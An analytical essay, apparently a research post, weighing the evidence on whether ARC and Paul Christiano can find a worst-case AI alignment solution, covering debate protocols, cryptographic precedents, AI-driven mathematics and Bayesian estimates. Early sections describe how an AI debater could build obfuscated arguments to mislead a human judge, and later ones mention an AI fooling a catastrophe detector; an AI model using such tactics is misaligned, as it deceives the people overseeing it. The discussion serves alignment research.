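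Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge might notice that one side's claims are much harder to check than the other's. They were more worried by ordinary physics questions, such as one about icebergs, because they could apparently build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then assumes it and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater can then argue from assumptions that almost certainly include a false one, without knowing which it is.

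An honest argument can look much the same, because it may also be long, a few errors would also ruin it, and the opponent can insist that it has an error somewhere. If a false argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks one random step will miss the flaw 9,999 times out of 10,000.

Barnes and Christiano had no fix. They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for flaws, or so robust that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

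### A repair and its conditions

Requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge could avoid the problem. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

The 2025 repair, prover-estimator debate, gives the second debater an easier job. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. Bob's estimates in the next round settle the bet, except in the last round, where a person's judgement settles it.

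Suppose Alice's argument needs ten subclaims to be true, and one is false, but nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90 per cent is too low for a particular subclaim, she wins 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Alice can't expect to profit without knowing which subclaim is false, so Bob can go on rejecting the conclusion.

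But Bob can say the same thing about an honest argument in which all ten subclaims are true. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so Alice would win very little. The protocol therefore needs arguments whose conclusions change little when there are small errors in the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong.

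The argument with ten essential subclaims has a ρ of 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. An appeal to the majority of studies on a drug can have a better ρ. If two thirds of the studies found that the drug works, a critic would have to overturn a quarter of those to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4 however many studies there are.

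For a debate with d levels and q subclaims at each, the July 2026 version of the paper proves two guarantees:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the breakdown is ρ-stable, Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, however powerful Bob is.
- Soundness: whatever Alice does, some Bob can hold Alice's average reward to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions Alice answers correctly and η is a small margin. This Bob needs on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² steps, each of which may consult Alice, where n is the length of the question.

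So Alice earns less if she answers wrongly. Because soundness doesn't require stability, a fragile argument may get a true claim rejected but should not get a false one accepted.

Each round can have only a few subclaims, because going from five to ten multiplies the q·2^(3q) part of Bob's required computation by about 65,000. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob as good as the one the proof shows to exist.

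The repair also had to be corrected. The original version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others). Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, raised another problem with the 2025 version. That version obtained stability by assuming that each subclaim had independent pieces of evidence, an assumption nobody running a debate can check. The corrected definition covers errors that occur together, which addresses the mathematical part of the objection but doesn't show how many real arguments are stable.

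In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues) presented another protocol, whose guarantee holds in the worst case instead of on average. Three months earlier, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is, in a precise sense, the best possible for each problem among "black-box" methods, which can ask questions and use the answers but can't see how they were produced.

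This supports Christiano's claim fairly well. Eight years after the original proposal, theorists have a solution for robust arguments and a proof that black-box methods can't do much better. But this is far from a worst-case solution to alignment. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, and Barnes and Christiano pointed out that an AI can also know things by generalising from data. The predictor in the ELK stories may know about the stolen diamond that way, with no argument that a debater could break into steps.

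### From stories to definitions

Cryptography is Christiano's main example of an informal game that became a precise theory. The change was quick. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the recipient can read it. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security in 1982.

Researchers needed the definition because an eavesdropper can sometimes work out a message without breaking the code. Suppose an eavesdropper knows that a message says either "buy" or "sell", and the system always encrypts the same word in the same way. The eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random, and required that no efficient eavesdropper could guess any property of a message noticeably better with the encrypted text than without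 it.

Cryptographers also turned this into a game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one and has to guess which. The system is secure if no efficient attacker guesses correctly noticeably more than 50 per cent of the time. An attack either works or fails, so a breaker no longer has to persuade anyone that a story is plausible.

The definition covered only attackers who eavesdrop. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a message by sending a web server about a million altered messages and observing its error responses. Theorists had already defined security against attackers who can get messages decrypted, but the system's designers had not used a scheme that met that standard. This fits Christiano's view that practical systems often fail because people ignore attacks that theorists can describe.

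### Impossible, then possible

The search for program obfuscation ended with an impossibility proof for one version of the problem and a solution for another. The strongest version requires that someone who has the scrambled program can learn only what they could learn by running it. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program.

They used a pair of programs with two long, random secrets, a and b. Program C outputs b if its input is a, and otherwise outputs 0. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

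Someone who can only run C and D will almost certainly never guess a, so C will look like a program that always outputs 0. But someone who has the code of C, however scrambled, can run D on it and get a 1. So the code always reveals something that running the programs does not. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into one program that nobody can obfuscate in this sense.

Christiano would count this sort of hard case as a win for the breaker. It takes a few lines to state and defeats every possible scheme. Nobody has found a case like it for ELK.

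The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which this counterexample doesn't rule out. Nobody had a plausible way to achieve it for twelve years, until Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate in 2013. Other researchers then found attacks on many of the tools these candidates used. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction that is secure if several well-studied assumptions hold.

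Someone who judged the weaker goal by its first decade would have been too pessimistic. But the people working on it knew exactly what they were looking for and could tell when a candidate failed, whereas ARC still has no formal definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it wants.

### Proofs that missed an attack

Wei Dai was pessimistic partly because a precise definition can still omit something important. Christiano had suggested the login system SSH as a test of how hard such omissions are to find, and its history is useful here.

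In 2002, Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre published security proofs for several versions of SSH's encryption. Seven years later, Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson found an attack that the proofs didn't cover:

1. Each SSH packet begins with an encrypted number that gives its length. The receiver has to decrypt this number before it knows how much data to wait for.
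2. The attacker takes a block from someone's encrypted message and sends it as the start of a new packet, so the receiver reads part of the secret message as a length.
3. The attacker then sends data a little at a time until the receiver reports an error. The amount of data sent by then reveals the supposed length, and so reveals part of the message.

The attack had only about a one in 262,000 chance of recovering 32 bits of a message, because most blocks decrypt to an impossible length and the connection closes. The 2002 proofs should still have ruled it out for some of the versions they covered, but they treated each packet as if it arrived whole. In 2010, Paterson and Watson proved that one of SSH's encryption modes was secure in a model where data arrives in pieces.

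Wi-Fi has a similar history. In 2005, researchers published a security proof for the handshake in its WPA2 standard. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which can expose the data it sends. The proof's model did not include when a device installs its key.

Both attacks are easy to explain, but specialists took seven and twelve years to publish them. The delays count somewhat against Christiano's guess that an interested layperson could usually find such a weakness. They also suggest that an alignment scheme could survive several years of attack because every breaker has the same wrong idea of how training works. Researchers could correct their model and prove a new theorem after SSH failed, but developers might not get that chance after a failure by a very powerful AI.

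### How long conjectures stay open

These cases are famous partly because researchers made progress on them, so they may give too favourable an impression. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study by the research group AI Impacts, covers a larger sample, drawn from mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The group collected the conjectures in 2014 and checked in 2020 which had been resolved. Its statistical method accounts for the conjectures still open as well as those resolved.

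The results fit a half-life of 117 years, so about half of the conjectures remain open after 117 years and about a quarter after 234. Christiano's claim has no deadline, so it could be true even at this pace, but the answers to most theory problems might then come much too late to help.

Bergal warns that several biases could distort the half-life. It would be too short if people are more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, and too long if conjectures become famous because they are unusually hard. There is also little data on the longest waits. Mathematicians settle many questions before anyone thinks to list them as conjectures, so the half-life describes problems that have already resisted some effort better than it describes new ones.

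### What AI has done to the pace

Until recently, the main change was that AI could search long lists of problems for easy ones. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described the results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Nobody can calculate a success rate when the failures go unreported.

In October, OpenAI released a large batch of results along with the number of problems its model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model got results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 6 per cent of all the problems it tried. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

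The most famous problems have been resolved even faster. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. At Bergal's half-life, about 0.3 of 100 conjectures would be resolved in six months, so the recent rate is roughly a hundred times higher. The two lists differ, and the remaining problems may be harder, but these differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

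AI can help builders as well as breakers. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report that counterexamples made up 21 per cent of OpenAI's batch.

An AI has also played the breaker against a new assumption in theoretical computer science. A paper for STOC 2026, a leading conference in the field, proposed a hypothesis about the "AND code". Suppose a polynomial is zero whenever certain AND constraints hold. The hypothesis was that one can write the polynomial as a combination of those constraints, using coefficients that are not much larger overall than the polynomial's own. By the end of May, Jin (2026) had proved in *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* that some such polynomials need exponentially larger coefficients. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro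 found the core idea, and Jin verified and reorganised the proof.

If ARC could state its own assumptions this precisely, it might learn within months whether they are false. It has already stated the computational no-coincidence conjecture this precisely, and someone could give that conjecture to an AI today. The matching sampling principle is harder to give to an AI in full. An AI could search for estimators that are accurate and fast enough, but a person would still have to judge whether each one was mechanistic.

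### Problems without a score

Even in mathematics, someone has to decide what the question is. When the mathematician Thomas Bloom compiled a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, some were ambiguous, and he had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In OpenAI's October release, 42 per cent of the results came with complete computer-checked proofs, but when Leech and colleagues wrote about them, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

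An Erdős problem usually needs only a small clarification, but in worst-case alignment people still disagree about which failure stories are plausible and what an AI "knows". An answer to the wrong version of the problem could be worse than useless. For example, an AI might prove a scheme safe under a definition that leaves out the most dangerous behaviour, much as the SSH proofs left out data that arrives in pieces.

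AI does very well at alignment research when a score can replace this judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that the agents at Anthropic that beat human researchers' ideas did so in an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods, while the human researchers could not revise theirs. The choice of score still mattered, because methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise.

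Judging proposals without a score is closer to what a builder or breaker does, and AI has been much worse at it. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is only about two standard errors better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

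The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would work. Humans also disagreed with the labels almost a quarter of the time, so the test may be hard partly because the question has no clear answer. But the newer models' scores give no sign that progress in mathematics has carried over to this kind of judgement.

ARC nevertheless wants to automate its work as quickly as possible. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says its researchers already use AI extensively, and he advertises for an "automation lead" to build better tools and get access to models and computing power. He also expects limits, because people may struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them, and some work may be hard to divide among many AIs when there is little time.

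Where ARC has no score to give an AI, its researchers would still have to judge for themselves, for example, whether a low estimated risk of catastrophe means that a model is safe to use.

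## How much does slow progress count against a solution existing?

More than five years after Christiano described his bet, nobody has found a worst-case solution. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much this should lower our confidence that one exists. Evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely, in proportion to the ratio of the two likelihoods. A search is certain to fail if no solution exists, and may fail even if one does. Failure therefore always counts somewhat against a solution existing, but it counts for little if the search was unlikely to succeed anyway.

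Let p be the probability, before the search begins, that a solution exists. Let h be the chance of finding it in any one year if it does exist. After t years without success, the probability that a solution exists is:

p(1 − h)^t / (p(1 − h)^t + 1 − p)

The term p(1 − h)^t is the chance that a solution exists and the searchers have missed it every year. The term 1 − p is the chance that there was never anything to find. Nobody has measured p or h, so the inputs here and in the calculations below are illustrative. With p at 40 per cent and t at five years, the results are:

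| Chance of finding an existing solution each year (h) | Chance of missing it for five years | Probability that one exists after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 34% |
| 20% | 33% | 18% |
| 50% | 3% | 2% |

Two people who both started with a 40 per cent probability that a solution exists could now be at 34 per cent and 2 per cent without either having made a mistake. The size of the update depends almost entirely on h, the chance of finding a solution in a given year if one exists, because five years without a solution multiply the odds that one exists by (1 − h)^5, whatever the starting probability. If solutions were found at the rate at which famous mathematical conjectures used to be resolved, with half still open after 117 years, h would be about 0.6 per cent. Five years without a solution would then lower 40 per cent only to about 39 per cent.

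It is more realistic to be unsure about h, the yearly chance of finding a solution if one exists. If 5 per cent and 50 per cent seem equally likely at the start, five years without a solution lower the probability that one exists from 40 to 21 per cent. There is also now a 96 per cent chance that any solution that exists is hard to find. The chance of finding one in the following year therefore falls much further, from 11 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Slow progress is stronger evidence against finding a solution soon than against one existing.

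### When neither side wins

This formula counts only the failure to find a solution. Christiano's method can also succeed by explaining why worst-case alignment is impossible, and nobody has done that either.

A commenter on *My research methodology* compared Christiano's approach to advice from Nancy Lynch, a theorist who studies how networks of computers can work together. To prove that a task is impossible, Lynch alternates between looking for a proof and looking for a way to do the task, switching whenever she gets stuck. Working only on the impossibility proof is risky because the task may turn out to be possible. A group that works like this has some chance of success whether or not the task is possible. If it finds neither a method nor a proof, the missing method is evidence that the task is impossible, and the missing proof is evidence that it is possible.

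That leaves three hypotheses to compare:

- Solvable: a worst-case solution exists, and people working this way can find it.
- Impossible: no worst-case solution exists, and people working this way can find out why.
- Unsettled: this kind of work won't produce an answer, because the problem is too vague to have one or too hard for anyone to find it in a useful amount of time.

Suppose that these start at 40, 30 and 30 per cent and that researchers have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a solution if the problem is solvable, or an explanation if it is impossible.

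| Hypothesis | At the start | Chance of five silent years | After five silent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| Impossible | 30% | 33% | 19% |
| Unsettled | 30% | 100% | 57% |

The odds of "solvable" to "impossible" are still four to three, as they were at the start. Both have lost probability, all of it to "unsettled".

A problem that stays unsettled may still have a solution that nobody can reach. If that accounts for half of the "unsettled" probability, the total probability that a solution exists has fallen only from 55 to 53 per cent, while the probability that people can find it this way has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent. (The half where the problem is too vague is awkward to count, because there may be no fact about whether a solution exists until somebody decides what would qualify as one.)

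A solution may not be as easy to find as an explanation of why none exists, or the reverse. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has spent most of its time since 2022 developing one approach, and much less trying to prove that every approach fails. If the yearly chance of finding an impossibility explanation were only 5 per cent, the three hypotheses would end up at about 20, 35 and 45 per cent. "Impossible" would then be more likely than "solvable", even though nobody had produced an argument for it. But a breaker needs only one sufficiently general hard case, which might be easier to find than a solution. If the yearly chance were 50 per cent, "impossible" would drop to 2 per cent.

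Christiano seems to have expected failure to look more like the "unsettled" case than a clean impossibility proof. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he called ARC's project of explaining neural networks "crazily ambitious" and said it had a reasonable chance of being impossible. If it failed, he thought the most likely reason was that what ARC wanted from an explanation was "either incoherent or intractably difficult". Researchers can prove that precise requirements can't be met, but if the requirements are vague, they may only find, year after year, that no proposal feels right.

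### How much searching has anyone done?

Five years of slow progress by two people is much weaker evidence against a solution existing than five years of slow progress by two thousand. At the end of 2021, ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. The ELK contest then brought in 197 proposals. If each took a week, which is probably an overestimate for many of them, the contest added about four person-years of work.

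ARC has grown since then, but not by much. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, describes it as a "small non-profit research group". ARC credits six people, including Christiano, with one project from before his return. If it averaged five researchers over five years, that would be 25 researcher-years, though the real total could easily be half or twice that.

If researchers have spent 25 researcher-years on the problem, the three values of h in the first table correspond to chances of about 1, 4 and 13 per cent that one researcher solves it in one year. Anyone who thinks the search so far is nearly conclusive must believe that each researcher had about a one-in-eight chance every year. That is hard to believe of a problem that Christiano thought might be as hard as P versus NP. A chance of 1 per cent seems more reasonable, and it leaves the probability that a solution exists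 at about 34 per cent. Halving the estimate of total effort would raise this to 37 per cent, and doubling it would lower it to 29 per cent.

Much of this work also explored only one kind of solution. ARC spent about a year proposing and breaking many different ELK schemes, and since then it has mostly tried to explain neural networks. If the solution depends on some unrelated idea, hardly anyone has looked for it since 2022. Few of the interpretability researchers who hoped to understand networks completely were looking for a scheme that would survive every failure story, though one could still count them as part of this effort, since Christiano thinks the most ambitious of their work is quite similar to ARC's.

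Christiano has never spent five uninterrupted years on the search. He moved from theory to more applied work in 2016, which he says is largely why his theoretical views stopped changing so quickly. By the time of the 2023 interview, he was also helping to persuade AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, which commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. He then left to work for the US government. When he returned in August 2026, he planned to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research, but he still works one day a week at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

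If the search depended heavily on Christiano, it should have slowed down while he was away. But a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes in *Competing with sampling* that theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. This evidence is imperfect, because Christiano still contributed to at least one project before he came back, and faster progress on ARC's current goal doesn't necessarily mean faster progress towards a worst-case solution. Still, it suggests that his absence does little to explain why no such solution has been found, and that his return may not raise h dramatically.

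David Matolcsi's experience makes it harder to estimate how much effort went into the search. He wrote that Christiano and Xu understood ARC's plans best, and that in about 15 months there he never learned to describe those plans in a way that sounded right to them. If even a mathematician working on the project full time could not fully grasp it, fewer people than ARC's staff were really searching for Christiano's solution, so their lack of success is weaker evidence against a solution existing. But a plan this hard to explain may also be vague, which favours "unsettled".

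Other researchers' lack of interest could also be evidence against a solution existing, if they had good reasons for it. Christiano said many people who heard about his method felt he had set himself an impossible task. But anyone who took their scepticism into account when choosing p would be counting it twice by updating on it now. The same applies to the schemes Christiano had abandoned by 2021, including the early versions of iterated amplification, because his estimates that year already reflected those failures.

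Researcher-years are also becoming a poor measure of effort. People and AI systems resolved about a third of the most discussed open problems in mathematics in six months of 2026. If ARC can state a question precisely enough to give to an AI, the question may get more attention in the next year than it did in the previous five, and a continued lack of progress would then count much more against a solution existing. For the parts of the problem that still depend on human judgement, the old rate of progress may be a better guide to future progress.

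### Have the odds fallen?

ARC's researchers have given several estimates of their chances, and the numbers appear to have fallen by more than half.

| When | Whose estimate | Odds | What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Christiano | 25–50% | People find a strategy that has no plausible failure story | None |
| 2023 | Christiano | 10–20% | ARC gets accurate explanations that work for every use it has in mind | None stated |
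| 2025 | ARC's researchers, according to Matolcsi | 10–20% | ARC's ambitious plans succeed | None stated |
| August 2026 | Christiano | About 10% | ARC can explain trained models efficiently, handle real-world data and answer questions that sampling can't | Before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete |

The 2021 estimate covers anyone succeeding with any strategy, however long it takes, while the 2026 estimate covers only one organisation succeeding with one approach before a deadline, so someone could give both without having changed their mind. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that people eventually find a strategy, a 50 per cent chance that any such strategy is the one ARC is now pursuing, and a 50 per cent chance that ARC would finish it in time. The chance that ARC succeeds before the deadline is then 10 per cent.

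The 2023 estimate is more comparable to the 2026 one because both are about ARC's explanations. In the interview, Christiano put the chance of "best case success" at 10 to 20 per cent, and gave higher odds to smaller results that would still be useful. The 2026 estimate of "about 10 per cent" is at the bottom of that range, so the change may be very small.

The deadline could explain all of it. In 2023, Patel summarised Christiano's forecast for very powerful AI as a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. By late 2026, Christiano thought AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. A project with less time is less likely to finish, even if its approach looks just as good. With p at 40 per cent and h at 5 per cent, a group has about a 16 per cent chance of success in ten years but only 6 per cent in three. If help from AI doubled h to 10 per cent,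 the three-year chance would rise to about 11 per cent. We therefore can't tell from Christiano's estimates whether he has become more pessimistic about the approach, more optimistic, or neither.

The disagreement between colleagues is larger than any change over time. Matolcsi's estimate was about zero. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, but said that with so much at stake, he would have had a reason to stay if his estimate were any higher. So his estimate partly reflects a decision about his career. Even so, people with access to the same unpublished work reached very different conclusions, which suggests that the work had produced little decisive evidence either way.

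Measuring an update requires two estimates of the probability of the same event, made at different times. In 2021, Christiano gave a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution is possible. *Returning to ARC* gives no new figure for this. Its estimates concern explanations of neural networks, which might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a worst-case solution.

### Has ARC moved the target?

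In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to train an AI to report what it knows. At the end of 2024, ARC described its work on its website as formalising explanations of neural networks, so that people could identify when a new input might lead to unusual behaviour. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account from a year later, describes another change of goal, with research organised around the matching sampling principle. By June 2026, ARC listed anomaly detection, the centre of its plan in 2022, as an optional ingredient.

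A group that keeps changing its goal can stop its estimate from falling far, however long it fails. Suppose the initial chance that a solution exists (p) is 40 per cent, and the chance of finding it each year if it exists (h) is 20 per cent. After five years without a solution, the chance that one exists falls to 18 per cent. But someone who counts only the two years or so that ARC has spent on its current goal would get 30 per cent. If a group chose a new goal every two years and went back to 40 per cent each time, its estimate would never fall below 30 per cent, even after a century of failure.

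One way to avoid this is to keep two counts. Only the time ARC has spent on its current approach counts against the claim that this approach will work, while every year since 2021 counts against the claim that some worst-case solution is within reach, whatever ARC was working on. Several dropped goals in a row are not very surprising in themselves, though. If three independent goals each had a 40 per cent chance of success, all three would fail about 22 per cent of the time.

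ARC's work on rare failures is the most suspicious case. Hilton describes how his team tried to estimate the probability of very rare outputs from language models with one to four layers. Some methods used the model's internals. Others used importance sampling, which treats the model as a black box, samples more heavily from inputs likely to produce the rare output, and then corrects for the skewed sample. The methods that used internals did better than ordinary random sampling, but the best black-box methods did better still. The team then moved on to theory about simpler networks with random weights, where it aimed to match ordinary random sampling.

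A critic could say that ARC lost to a strong baseline on real language models, then switched to a weaker baseline and easier networks. This is partly fair, since ARC's methods had already beaten the weaker baseline, ordinary sampling, in the earlier experiments. But the new goal is much harder in another respect, because the full matching sampling principle covers every network of every design, at every level of accuracy, whereas the earlier experiments covered a few small models. ARC hasn't given up on the stronger baseline either. Christiano says ARC believes that, on every problem, structural estimates improve faster with more computation than the best method based on running the model. One would also expect theorists to start with simple networks, whether or not the earlier results had disappointed them.

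A better reason for concern is that ARC could reach its new goal and still be far from the old one. Beating sampling would help developers estimate how often an AI causes a catastrophe, but only if the AI can't fool the system that recognises catastrophes. That risk is much closer to the original ELK problem, and *Competing with sampling* mostly sets it aside.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC will eventually have to do the philosophical work of defining a good outcome by what causes people's observations rather than by the observations themselves. ARC has not done much on this recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. That order of work is sensible if he is right about the bottleneck. But while the philosophical work remains unfinished, success with sampling would be only partial evidence that the problem from 2021 has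 a solution.

The strongest argument that the changes are progress is that ARC's failures are now easier to detect. In 2021, a breaker's story succeeded if it seemed plausible enough, whereas ARC can now measure its estimates against sampling. Similarly, the visitor thought ELK made sense as philosophy but struggled to see what experiments one could run on current models. ARC also can no longer attribute a failure to facts about a network's computations that have no explanation.

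Clearer tests help only if ARC acts on the results, and its record with deadlines is mixed. ARC changed direction in 2022, the year Christiano had expected to find out if the theory was failing. It may have been responding to signs of failure, or it may have found a way to avoid stopping. Its later six-month forecast for progress on explanations was much too optimistic. Christiano's latest deadline for recognising a failure is August 2027. If ARC still has no general method for even the smallest models by then, and responds by choosing a new goal, it will be much harder to regard its changes of direction as progress.

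There have also been some real results so far, most importantly the theorems about wide random networks. But a result is evidence for a solution only if it was more likely in a world with a solution than in one without. Good mathematicians could well have proved these theorems in either. If the chance of proving them was 90 per cent with a solution and 70 per cent without, the theorems would raise an 18 per cent probability that a solution exists to about 22 per cent. An explanation of a trained network would be much stronger evidence, because such an explanation would be much less likely if ARC's approach were hopeless.

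### What would separate the hypotheses?

The most informative result in the near future would be a general method that explains AlgZoo's small trained models. Suppose ARC has a 50 per cent chance of finding such a method by August 2027 if the problem is solvable, 5 per cent if it is impossible, and 15 per cent if it is unsettled. If the prior probabilities of these three cases are 25, 19 and 57 per cent, finding the method would raise the probability that the problem is solvable by about 32 points, to 57 per cent, while not finding it by then would lower that probability by about 9 points, to 16 per cent.

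Even a success on small models would leave open whether the method works on full-size ones. Researchers could find out by measuring how quickly the compute needed for an explanation grows with model size. For instance, if making a network ten times larger multiplied the compute for training by 100 and for explaining by 1,000, explanations would soon need too much compute to be practical. That growth rate would count heavily against ARC's approach, but less against worst-case solutions in general, unless someone could show why every method must run into the same problem.

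A breaker would need to find a counterexample that defeats whole families of schemes at once to make it much more likely that no solution exists. One example would be a realistic training process that reliably creates networks with important behaviour that nobody can explain with reasonable resources, even after watching every step of training. A refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture would be less direct evidence, because the circuits that refuted it might look nothing like a trained network.

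Of the reasons the question is unsettled, the vagueness of the breaker's standard is the easiest to test, and nobody seems to have tried. Researchers could take a few dozen old ELK proposals, along with the failure stories that ARC's judges told about them, and ask several people who had not seen the verdicts which stories succeed. They could include some deliberately bad stories to check that participants weren't accepting everything. If careful people mostly agreed, the standard would be clearer than its critics think, even without a formal definition. If they often disagreed, further searching could not settle whether a worst-case solution exists until somebody made the standard more precise.

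If the problem is too hard instead of too vague, we would see ARC define a "mechanistic" estimate precisely and other researchers agree that the definition captures what they wanted. AI systems would then work on the resulting conjecture for a year or two without proving or refuting it, while comparable problems kept being solved. That lack of a result would be far more informative than the lack of one since 2021, because it would follow an intensive search for the answer to a question that everyone understood.
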